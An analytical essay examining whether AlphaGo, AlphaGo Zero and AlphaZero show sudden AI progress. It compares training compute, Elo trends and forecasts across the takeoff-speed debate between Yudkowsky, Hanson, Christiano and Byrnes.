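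AlphaZero's figures also point to one TPU per game. In Go, it ran 800 simulations in 0.2 seconds, the same speed as AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 in 0.4, and its 5,000 TPUs played 21 million games in 34 hours. With one TPU per game, that allows an average of 146 moves per game, which is plausible for Go. With four, it allows only about 36, which is far too few. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run therefore probably used between 1,000 and 2,000 TPUs, several hundred times the "4 TPUs" figure. Renting them at the same price would have cost less than $1 million.

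Yudkowsky's opening sentence also combines two training runs. The three-day version beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. The strongest AlphaGo came from a separate run of about 40 days, which used a network twice as deep and 29 million games, and reached a rating of 5,185. *Zero performance* (Pascutto, 2017) put the three-day version at around 4,300, below the 4,858 of AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten top professionals online in January 2017.

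### The same run on one machine

Silver and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero played at several points in the three-day run. The last column gives an estimate of when it would have reached each point if a single machine had played the training games, assuming 200 moves per game.

| What the program could do | DeepMind's run | One machine |
|---|---|---|
| Captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner | 3 hours | 6 months |
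| Showed the fundamentals of territory, influence and keeping groups of stones alive | 19 hours | 3.3 years |
| Outperformed AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours | 6 years |
| Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | 72 hours | 12 years |

The beginner stage is only approximate, because AlphaGo Zero didn't learn things in the order people do. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, a way of capturing stones by chasing them across the board, but the program learned them only much later in training.

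The method, the number of games and the final strength are the same in both columns. A single machine that started training in October 2017 would still be training in 2026, and probably no one would cite it as an example of sudden progress.

The two-year rise is different because it is measured in calendar time. DeepMind needed many chips for it, and Yudkowsky himself suggested that Google's TPUs might be one reason nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero. The rise also began just below professional level, when Go programs had been better than beginners for almost 30 years, so it is evidence about the top of the human range. Its size depends on how fast Go programs were already improving.

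Measuring progress in training hours also makes human knowledge look less useful than it was. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate expert players. The imitator played better at first, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours. A day of DeepMind's self-play would have taken one machine about four years, so that head start mattered to anyone with little hardware. One of the programmers who replied to Pascutto had two graphics cards and planned to start with some learning from examples, since he was "not trying to prove a breakthrough". He hoped to reach strong amateur level in six months.

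### Centuries of people and three days of chips

Yudkowsky compares centuries of a whole community's history with 3 days of running time on many chips. Counting games instead of time gives two very different answers.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post estimated that a serious Go player plays two games a day for 60 years, or about 44,000 in a lifetime. With 120 million players in history, that makes 5.3 trillion games, about a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero played. Each game has two players, so the estimate counts every game twice, and the ratio should be about half a million. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned from far fewer games than humanity has played, but from more than 110 times as many as one serious player plays in a lifetime.

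Other readers objected that the number of games is a poor measure of how people learn. Strong players also solve problems and discuss positions, and a million games between weak players may add nothing to what the best players know. A person who takes up Go today doesn't need centuries to learn it, because teachers and books pass on what earlier players found. The centuries reflect how slowly a scattered community of players discovered ideas while spending most of their time on other things.

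### Hanson's reply

Hanson did not dispute the three-day figure, and he agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's. But he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy.

In his view, computer science has long produced simple, general tools that far outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data. He thought AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new tool of this kind, but that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and that most of the work is in managing the complications. One more tool was therefore little evidence that a few simple ones would be enough for general AI. He accepted that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

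Hanson's reply would have been the same if the training had taken three hours or 12 years, because the disagreement was about how many separate parts a general AI needs. AlphaGo Zero is some evidence on this, since it did without many of the parts that earlier Go programs had needed. But Go is a single game with fixed rules, and Hanson was asking about the whole economy.

### AlphaZero's four hours in the press

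Two months later, reporters focused on AlphaZero's four hours of chess training. Dockrill wrote in *Google's AI has mastered all the chess knowledge in history* that the program had absorbed and surpassed all of humanity's chess knowledge in about the time it takes to drive from New York to Washington. The Week's *Google's AI became the world's best chess player in just four hours* compared the training time to the length of a long film. Dockrill doesn't mention the 5,000 TPUs that played the training games. AlphaZero also never saw a human game, so it hadn't absorbed human chess knowledge in any ordinary sense.

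Crowder (2018), in *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch*, pointed out that AlphaZero had practised far more than any person could, but mistakenly said it played 44 million games in the first four hours, when that was the total for the nine-hour run.

The Register's *Checkmate* soon reported objections from Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master. He noted that AlphaZero's training amounted to roughly two years on a single TPU. He also criticised the match against Stockfish, which was not the latest version and ran on an ordinary computer while AlphaZero ran on specialised chips. The limit of one minute per move also prevented Stockfish from saving time for critical positions, an ability its developers had worked hard to give it. DeepMind declined to comment because the paper was under review.

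Only the point about training hardware affects what the four hours mean. The others concern whether AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish. DeepMind later addressed the objection to the time limit with a match at three hours per game, which AlphaZero also won.

It is harder to settle how much the difference in hardware mattered in the match. gjm, a reader of Yudkowsky's post, estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power. He guessed that this much extra power would add about 240 Elo points to Stockfish's rating, more than AlphaZero's 100-point lead in the first match. Hippke's measurements of Stockfish suggest a gain of at most 170 points. Both figures depend on treating very different kinds of chip as interchangeable, and Stockfish could not have run on TPUs. Stockfish was so far above the best human that the match result hardly affects whether AlphaZero was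 superhuman.

### How long people have to react

Yudkowsky used the example again in *AGI Ruin*, published in 2022 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will be deadly. He writes in the first item that AlphaZero surpassed everything people knew about Go "after a day or so of self-play". This is about right, or even cautious, since Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours.

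Yudkowsky concludes that human ability sets no upper limit for AI. AlphaZero's success supports this for Go, regardless of the hardware used. He also concludes that events won't necessarily happen slowly enough for people to react, which depends on who is reacting.

Training time is the right measure for the engineers in charge of a run. If a system becomes dangerous partway through, they may have only hours to notice and stop it. They can get more time by using fewer chips. On a single TPU, AlphaZero would have needed more than four years to play the games it played in 8 hours of training.

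Governments and rival companies can start reacting much earlier, when weaker systems appear. AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, about two years before AlphaZero, and Go programs had been improving for decades before that. The 8 hours of training were therefore a small part of the warning that governments and companies had.

### Inventions and industries

By 2021, the argument was more about what comes before a training run than about how long the run takes. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano agreed that progress would be extremely fast if AI that improves AI behaved like AlphaZero, but he saw no reason to expect that it would. People can measure how well AI systems do AI research without human help, and he expected the systems to get steadily better at it rather than jump from almost no progress to very rapid progress.

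Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether general AI would be more like a single invention or an industry. His examples of inventions were the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano replied that inventions usually start out weak, and that by the time they matter, many people are investing in them and progress has become more predictable. He said large improvements had been possible in computer Go because so few people had invested in it. Even the atomic bomb, the most sudden case he could think of, took years and tens of billions of dollars.

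The most detailed recent case for a sudden invention comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects that language models will never lead to superintelligence, and that a new method closer to the way the brain learns will. He makes two striking guesses about it:

- Training an AI to human level from scratch would take roughly one gaming graphics card, and a thousandth of the compute that companies used to train language models in 2022.
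- Going from the first version that looks impressive to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, the AI 2027 scenario puts the same step at millions of person-years.

Byrnes offers the human brain as proof that such a method exists. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and people with that same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. This is good evidence that a powerful and fairly simple way of learning is possible, but much weaker evidence that researchers will find it suddenly or that it will run on one graphics card.

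Byrnes continued to defend this view as language models improved. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* began after the interviewer was surprised by how capable Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become. The two discussed brain-like AI as a qualitatively different next generation of AI.

### When a short run would mean a sudden jump

There is a better argument for caring about short training runs. Suppose that no existing AI comes close to human level at some task, and then a laboratory discovers a method that works. If it already has enough chips, the first superhuman system could be only days away, even after decades without success. The warning that other people get is

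warning = research still needed after the first visible sign + training time

If the first term is close to zero, training time provides nearly all the warning. The danger is greater if the laboratory keeps its discovery secret, because outsiders may have no warning until the training run ends.

AlphaZero shows that the second term can be small. DeepMind used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, and adjusted only the amount of random exploration for each game. Even people who had read about AlphaGo Zero's method didn't necessarily expect it to work in chess. In October 2017, gjm and another reader of Yudkowsky's post discussed whether it would, and gjm suspected that a chess program might do best with no neural network. DeepMind announced AlphaZero less than two months later.

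Showing that the first term can also be small requires evidence about discovery. One kind is the record of weaker systems that used similar methods. Silver and colleagues list several chess programs that learned to evaluate positions before AlphaZero did.

| Program | Year | How it learned | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroChess | 1995 | Predicting how positions and games would turn out | Won 13% of games against GnuChess, another program |
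| KnightCap | 2000 | Playing a strong program | Human master |
| Meep | 2009 | Self-play from random settings | Won 13 of 15 games against international masters |
| Giraffe | 2015 | Self-play | About international master |
| DeepChess | 2016 | Human expert games | Strong grandmaster |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Self-play from random settings | Above Stockfish |

Unlike AlphaZero, the first five of these programs relied on the standard search method of chess programs, and some used hand-made descriptions of the position. But programs that learned to evaluate positions had reached master level 17 years before AlphaZero's four-hour run. Someone following them would have had plenty of warning that learning could work in chess, though perhaps not that it would overtake Stockfish so soon.

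AlphaGo Zero's three days of training don't include the earlier work on its method. AlphaGo Master used the same basic algorithm and network design, along with human games and handmade features, and was already beating top Go professionals in January 2017. This means much of the method was working at least nine months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. The method also built on about ten years of research into Monte Carlo tree search.

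A sudden jump also requires that whoever finds the method has enough computing power to use it immediately. DeepMind did, but most people would have had to wait. Even with DeepMind's published method, Pascutto's volunteers needed about six months to train a superhuman Go program on more than 500 machines. If Byrnes is right about the single graphics card, such delays would disappear, and tens of thousands of people could train the system. His case for a sudden jump therefore depends heavily on that figure, which nobody can yet test.

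The history of other technologies could show how often valuable discoveries arrive without weaker versions before them. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the potential profits are very large. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. This shows that a valuable idea can stay out of reach for a long time, but not that it will work at full strength as soon as somebody finds it.

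According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson would be influenced by examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero's two design changes, each worth about 600 Elo points, are closer to such examples than its three days of training. But an innovation would have to bring similar gains in many kinds of work, not just Go, to matter much in his dispute with Yudkowsky.

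## AlphaGo on a calendar axis and on a compute axis

Estimates of how far AlphaGo put computer Go ahead of its earlier trend range from zero to more than a decade, depending on the starting point, the rating scale and whether the horizontal axis shows years or computing power.

### How to count the years

In AI Impacts' method, the size of a discontinuity in years is

discontinuity = (new record − old record) / earlier progress per year − years since the old record

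Estimating the earlier rate takes some judgement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier points and assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow another shape. The researchers used the average rate between the first and last points of the period that seemed relevant. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear break from a well-established trend. When the earlier points are few or scattered, a new point off the trend line is not very surprising.

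The formula subtracts the years since the old record, so catching up after a stall does not count. For example, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once scores zero.

Another approach is to measure how long a record lasted after it was set. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* does this for the Great Eastern, a British steamship built in 1858. A longer ship did not appear until 1899, so the Great Eastern was about 40 years early. AI Impacts looked backward instead, comparing the ship's tonnage with an exponential trend in earlier ships, and found it was around 400 years early.

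AlphaGo's lead was short by the forward-looking method. It beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and Leela Zero's volunteers had a superhuman program about two years later. But they were copying DeepMind's published method, so the gap is weak evidence of when anyone else would have found it on their own.

AI Impacts has not published a score for Go. In a list of research projects quoted by Sempere, it calls recent Go programs a "particularly important" case to check, with their Elo ratings adjusted for hardware. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity, but says the researchers had not investigated it. The Go result AI Impacts has published is Grace's crossing time of more than 30 years, which covers the whole human skill range and doesn't show how fast the most rapid progress was.

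### Forecasts from the trend before AlphaGo

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had recently been improving by about one dan a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade, or around 2024. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about eight years before that.

Other forecasts differ. Shortly before the match, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, collected several in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). The last row of the table comes from CNA, an American research organisation.

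| Forecast | Date it implies | AlphaGo's win in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolating in 2011 | 2015 | 1 year late |
| Michael Bowling, a games researcher, in 2015 | 2020 at the latest | Within the forecast |
| Bostrom, 2014 | About 2024 | 8 years early |
| "Most AI experts", according to CNA | 2031 to 2036 | 15 to 20 years early |

Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts on Go and thought people were picking out the most pessimistic remarks, so CNA's figure is weak evidence of what experts as a group believed.

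Yamashita and Bostrom both extrapolated from past progress, but their dates are nine years apart, probably because they assumed different distances to the top. Zen held 5 dan on the KGS server in 2011, so at one dan a year it would reach 9 dan in four more years. If the professional ranks count as nine further steps above 7 dan, a 6-dan program has ten steps left, which at one step a year fits Bostrom's decade. But professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ones, so counting ten steps exaggerates the distance.

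### How far ahead AlphaGo was

Paul Christiano made the most detailed attempt to measure the lead, in a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum. He estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 and had reached 4 to 5 dan by 2012. By DeepMind's ratings, the version that beat Fan Hui was another 4 to 5 stones stronger. Christiano put it within 1 to 2 stones of the best humans.

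The first two rows of the table follow from these estimates. The third is Christiano's own calculation for AlphaGo Zero, at an earlier rate of 200 Elo points a year. (He calls the program AlphaZero, but the chart he cites is from the AlphaGo Zero paper.)

| Level reached | Gain since 2012 | Years of earlier progress | Years that passed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 4 to 5 stones | 4 to 5 | About 4 | 0 to 1 |
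| Best human level, March 2016 | 5 to 7 stones | 5 to 7 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Strongest AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 3,200 Elo | 16 | 5 | 11 |

By these figures, AlphaGo beat the best human only slightly ahead of the trend. The larger jump came afterwards, when DeepMind's programs went far beyond the human range. Christiano first estimated that the final system was 5 or 6 years ahead of the trend. He raised that to 7 to 9 years after redoing the calculation in Elo and allowing for hardware and inflated ratings. He then settled on about 10.

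AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity is ten years, so small changes in assumptions can change the label. Christiano converts one stone to 230 Elo points. If the earlier rate was one stone a year instead of 200 points, AlphaGo Zero's 3,200 points equal 14 years of progress, and its lead falls from 11 years to 9, below the threshold.

Yudkowsky doubted the calculation. Going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. He worried that someone had picked handicap stones in hindsight as a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable, and he asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He also suspected that the early 5-dan ratings came from narrow conditions, such as fast games.

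Christiano answered that he was using "stone" as a name for a fixed Elo difference, and that the graph behind his trend predated AlphaGo. This answers the charge of hindsight, but the early ratings are still a weak point. Zen's 6 dan rank in 2012, for instance, did come from fast games. If earlier programs were weaker than their ranks suggested, AlphaGo's jump was bigger than those ranks imply.

In early 2016, Yudkowsky, citing DeepMind's paper, described AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui as at least a decade ahead of the trend. By Christiano's figures, it was between zero and one year ahead.

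Part of the disagreement is about the years just before AlphaGo. Brundage noticed that progress on KGS had slowed. In a comment quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI writer Gwern similarly said that programs based on tree search alone had stagnated and that even in 2021 they came nowhere near human champions. A smooth trend line through AlphaGo hides that the older method had stopped improving.

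Suppose Go programs made no progress between 2012 and 2015. AI Impacts' rule requires counting from 2012, which makes the win over Lee Sedol 1 to 3 years early. Someone who started counting from the same level in 2015 would have expected an improvement of one stone in the next year and seen 5 to 7, which makes the win 4 to 6 years early.

### Brundage's adjustment for hardware

Brundage thought AlphaGo was impressive but less sudden than it looked, because DeepMind had used far more hardware than earlier Go projects. Most of his evidence came from DeepMind's own tests of AlphaGo on different machines:

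- The smallest version used 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics chip (GPU). It had a rating of around 2200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, the best earlier programs in DeepMind's comparison.
- The largest had a rating of about 3170. It used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, compared with the 1,202 CPUs DeepMind used against Fan Hui.

More hardware during play added nearly 1,000 points to the same program, equal to almost five years of progress at the earlier rate of 200 points a year. Brundage found no other Go program that ran on more than about 36 CPUs, though Facebook's darkfmcts3 used 64 GPUs.

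He also extended the trend to the Lee Sedol match. DeepMind had run the hardware tests at two seconds a move, and extrapolating to about five minutes a move gave a rating of around 3500, roughly Lee's level. Constantin (2017), in *performance trends in ai*, interpreted the same tests more cautiously, saying that exponential growth in hardware brought linear growth in Elo at best. If the gains were already shrinking, the extrapolation was too optimistic. AlphaGo's victory did not settle whether they were, because DeepMind had improved the program as well as giving it more time.

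The smallest AlphaGo's modest rating would show that hardware accounted for nearly all of AlphaGo's advantage over older programs only if those programs would have gained just as much from the same machines. Nobody tested this, though Brundage himself suggested trying Crazy Stone or Zen on a comparable cluster.

We can make a rough estimate of the result from Grace's earlier finding that, in the middle of the range, doubling a Go program's computing power added about 100 Elo points. Going from 48 CPUs to 1,920 is a little over five doublings, or about 530 points. If Crazy Stone was rated 2100, the extra CPUs would have raised it to about 2630. The remaining gap of around 540 points to the largest AlphaGo, or 2.7 years of progress, would be due to better algorithms. This estimate ignores the GPUs, which Crazy Stone could not use, and assumes the gain per doubling stayed the same.

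There is also direct evidence of better algorithms. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's neural networks, without search, played about as well as the best earlier programs, which did search. Playing without search takes little computation per move, so a large cluster can't explain this result, although training the networks also took computation.

Brundage wanted to adjust for data and effort as well. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's program, and it trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games. He did not quantify either adjustment. AlphaGo Zero later became stronger than AlphaGo without training on any human games, which partly answers the question about data.

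Finally, he noted that other programs were improving quickly before DeepMind's announcement. Facebook's program gained 2 to 3 dan within a few months and reached 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen briefly held 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because it had started to use neural networks. Although these gains make AlphaGo look less exceptional, they make the field's progress look more sudden, since 2 to 3 dan in a few months is much faster than one dan a year.

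### Adjusting the earlier trend too

To adjust for hardware, Christiano attributed one of the 4 to 5 stones gained by the Fan Hui version of AlphaGo to extra compute during play. That leaves a gain of 3 to 4 stones in about four years, which looks slightly slower than the old rate of one stone a year.

But the old rate also included better hardware. Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of it, so everything else had contributed half a stone a year, or 2 stones in four years. At that rate, 3 to 4 stones is 6 to 8 years of progress. Excluding hardware from both the old rate and AlphaGo's gain therefore increases AlphaGo's lead to 2 to 4 years, up from 0 to 1.

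The result depends a lot on how much of AlphaGo's gain came from hardware. Brundage's comparison puts the hardware gain at nearly 1,000 points, which is about four stones on Christiano's scale, rather than the one stone Christiano subtracted. Subtracting four stones would leave a gain of at most one, and AlphaGo would be 2 to 4 years behind the trend. They probably used different baselines. Brundage started from a machine with one GPU, while the single-machine AlphaGo in DeepMind's main comparison already had eight.

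Both adjustments also mainly account for the hardware used during play. Earlier programs needed far less training than AlphaGo, if any, so including training compute would reduce its lead further. For AlphaGo Zero, Christiano subtracted about 3 stones for compute in one estimate and at least 2 years in another, and most of the lead remains in both.

### Spending can jump too

Even if hardware, data and staff explained all of AlphaGo's progress, and it sat exactly on the compute trend, professional players would still have met a program that could beat them years before Bostrom's date. Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’*, writes that tens of millions of people watched the Lee Sedol match online. Those viewers experienced the progress in calendar time, regardless of the resources DeepMind had used.

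Predicting a date from a trend in compute also requires a forecast of the compute. Brundage argued that people could have expected faster progress once a large company put real effort into Go. About a year before he wrote, experts at a game AI gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress, but they did not know when that effort would come or how large it would be. computer-go.info dates the large corporate investment to early 2016, "and probably earlier but privately".

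The steamship Great Eastern is a similar case. Sempere credits it partly to its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, and suggests that one person who explores, or who disregards economic incentives, can produce a sizeable discontinuity. Go also offered DeepMind little direct profit, so a forecast based on what Go programs could earn would not have predicted AlphaGo.

The timing of the AlphaGo project affected the size of its jump in skill. Brundage suggested that if someone had first tried its methods 10 or 20 years later, hardware might have taken the program from amateur to superhuman level in one step. The same methods would probably have failed 10 or 20 years before AlphaGo. These outcomes are points on one curve when plotted against compute, but they would look very different on a calendar axis.

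Outsiders also see only what a laboratory publishes. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks how many designs DeepMind tried and how good the second-best one was. If DeepMind discarded many versions of intermediate strength, its internal progress was smoother than the public record. That would help explain the jump, but outsiders would have had no more warning.

### Ways to make a jump look small

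Averaging over a long period can hide a late acceleration. Suppose Go programs gained one stone a year for 28 years and then four stones a year for two. The average over the 30 years is 1.2 stones a year, only a fifth higher than if the rate had never changed. The real case is similar, since Christiano estimates that AlphaGo Zero was about 8 stones stronger than the AlphaGo of two years before. Grace's 30-year figure is correct, but we can't tell from it whether the last two years were unusual.

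Measuring a jump in years of past progress can also make it look smaller if the field was already moving fast. A Go program that went from beginner to superhuman overnight would skip the 30 to 49 years that the crossing took. AI Impacts would call that a moderate discontinuity. A large one is 100 years or more, which would require a gain of 20,000 Elo points at once, nearly ten times the width of the human range in chess.

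Measuring progress relative to compute removes any part of the surprise that came from increased spending. Brundage's forecasts for Atari games are an example, with scores scaled so that 0% means random play and 100% matches a professional tester. He predicted that the best median score would rise from about 150% in 2016 to 300–500% by the end of 2017. Ape-X reached 434%, so the forecast came true, but Ape-X used far more computing power and playing time than the 2016 systems. The best score he knew of with resources comparable to theirs was 223%.

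In Brundage's *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), the Atari researcher Marc Bellemare comments that such results partly measure how many resources researchers have. That is a good reason to use the 223% figure to measure how much the algorithms improved, but the 434% figure is the right one for what the best Atari program could do at the end of 2017.

AlphaGo Zero's progress also looks slower when measured by practice instead of calendar time. The strongest version trained for about 40 days, but playing its training games one after another, at an hour each, would take about 3,300 years.

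### The axes behind Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views

Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo is mainly about calendar time. In a passage that Issawiki quotes, he says that AlphaGo contained only a small amount of innovation compared with earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". The underlying techniques had improved step by step, but playing strength had not risen smoothly to AlphaGo's level.

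He expects the same of more general AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains his view that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to plot, without looking gradual at the time. The article gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

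But Yudkowsky also expects jumps that more compute would not explain. His example is human evolution, where the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, yet only the second increase led to science and nuclear weapons. If AI progressed the same way, a plot of ability against compute would still show a jump. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies will try to make their systems useful at every stage.

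Christiano uses both axes. He grants that AlphaGo's lead was about ten years and attributes it to the lack of earlier investment in Go. He treats language models the same way. When Yudkowsky asked how he would measure the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3, Christiano called it "a lot of progress", but added that spending 100 times more is a lot more money.

His forecast for AI as a whole, however, is in calendar time. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His argument from compute supports that forecast only if spending rises gradually, as he thinks it usually does for important technologies. He therefore expects far fewer cases like AlphaGo in a world that invests trillions of dollars in AI.

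The history of board games fits this, though two games are weak evidence. Chess programs received much more development effort than Go programs, and AI Impacts found no jump in chess ratings equal to more than ten years of progress. The 2007 jump it uses as an illustration was equal to just over five years.

Repeating DeepMind's move would also cost far more now. According to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018), the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018. A company could once go from one GPU to 280 at little expense. A 280-fold increase on the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026 would cost $14 trillion.

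That limit applies to a company's whole budget, but not to each method it funds. A laboratory could test a new method on a few hundred chips, find that the method works, and then run it on a few hundred thousand chips the laboratory already owns. Total spending would stay on trend while the compute used for that method grew a thousandfold. Christiano's argument therefore depends on companies noticing promising methods early and funding them in proportion to their promise. Yudkowsky thinks companies can overlook the method that matters until it works.
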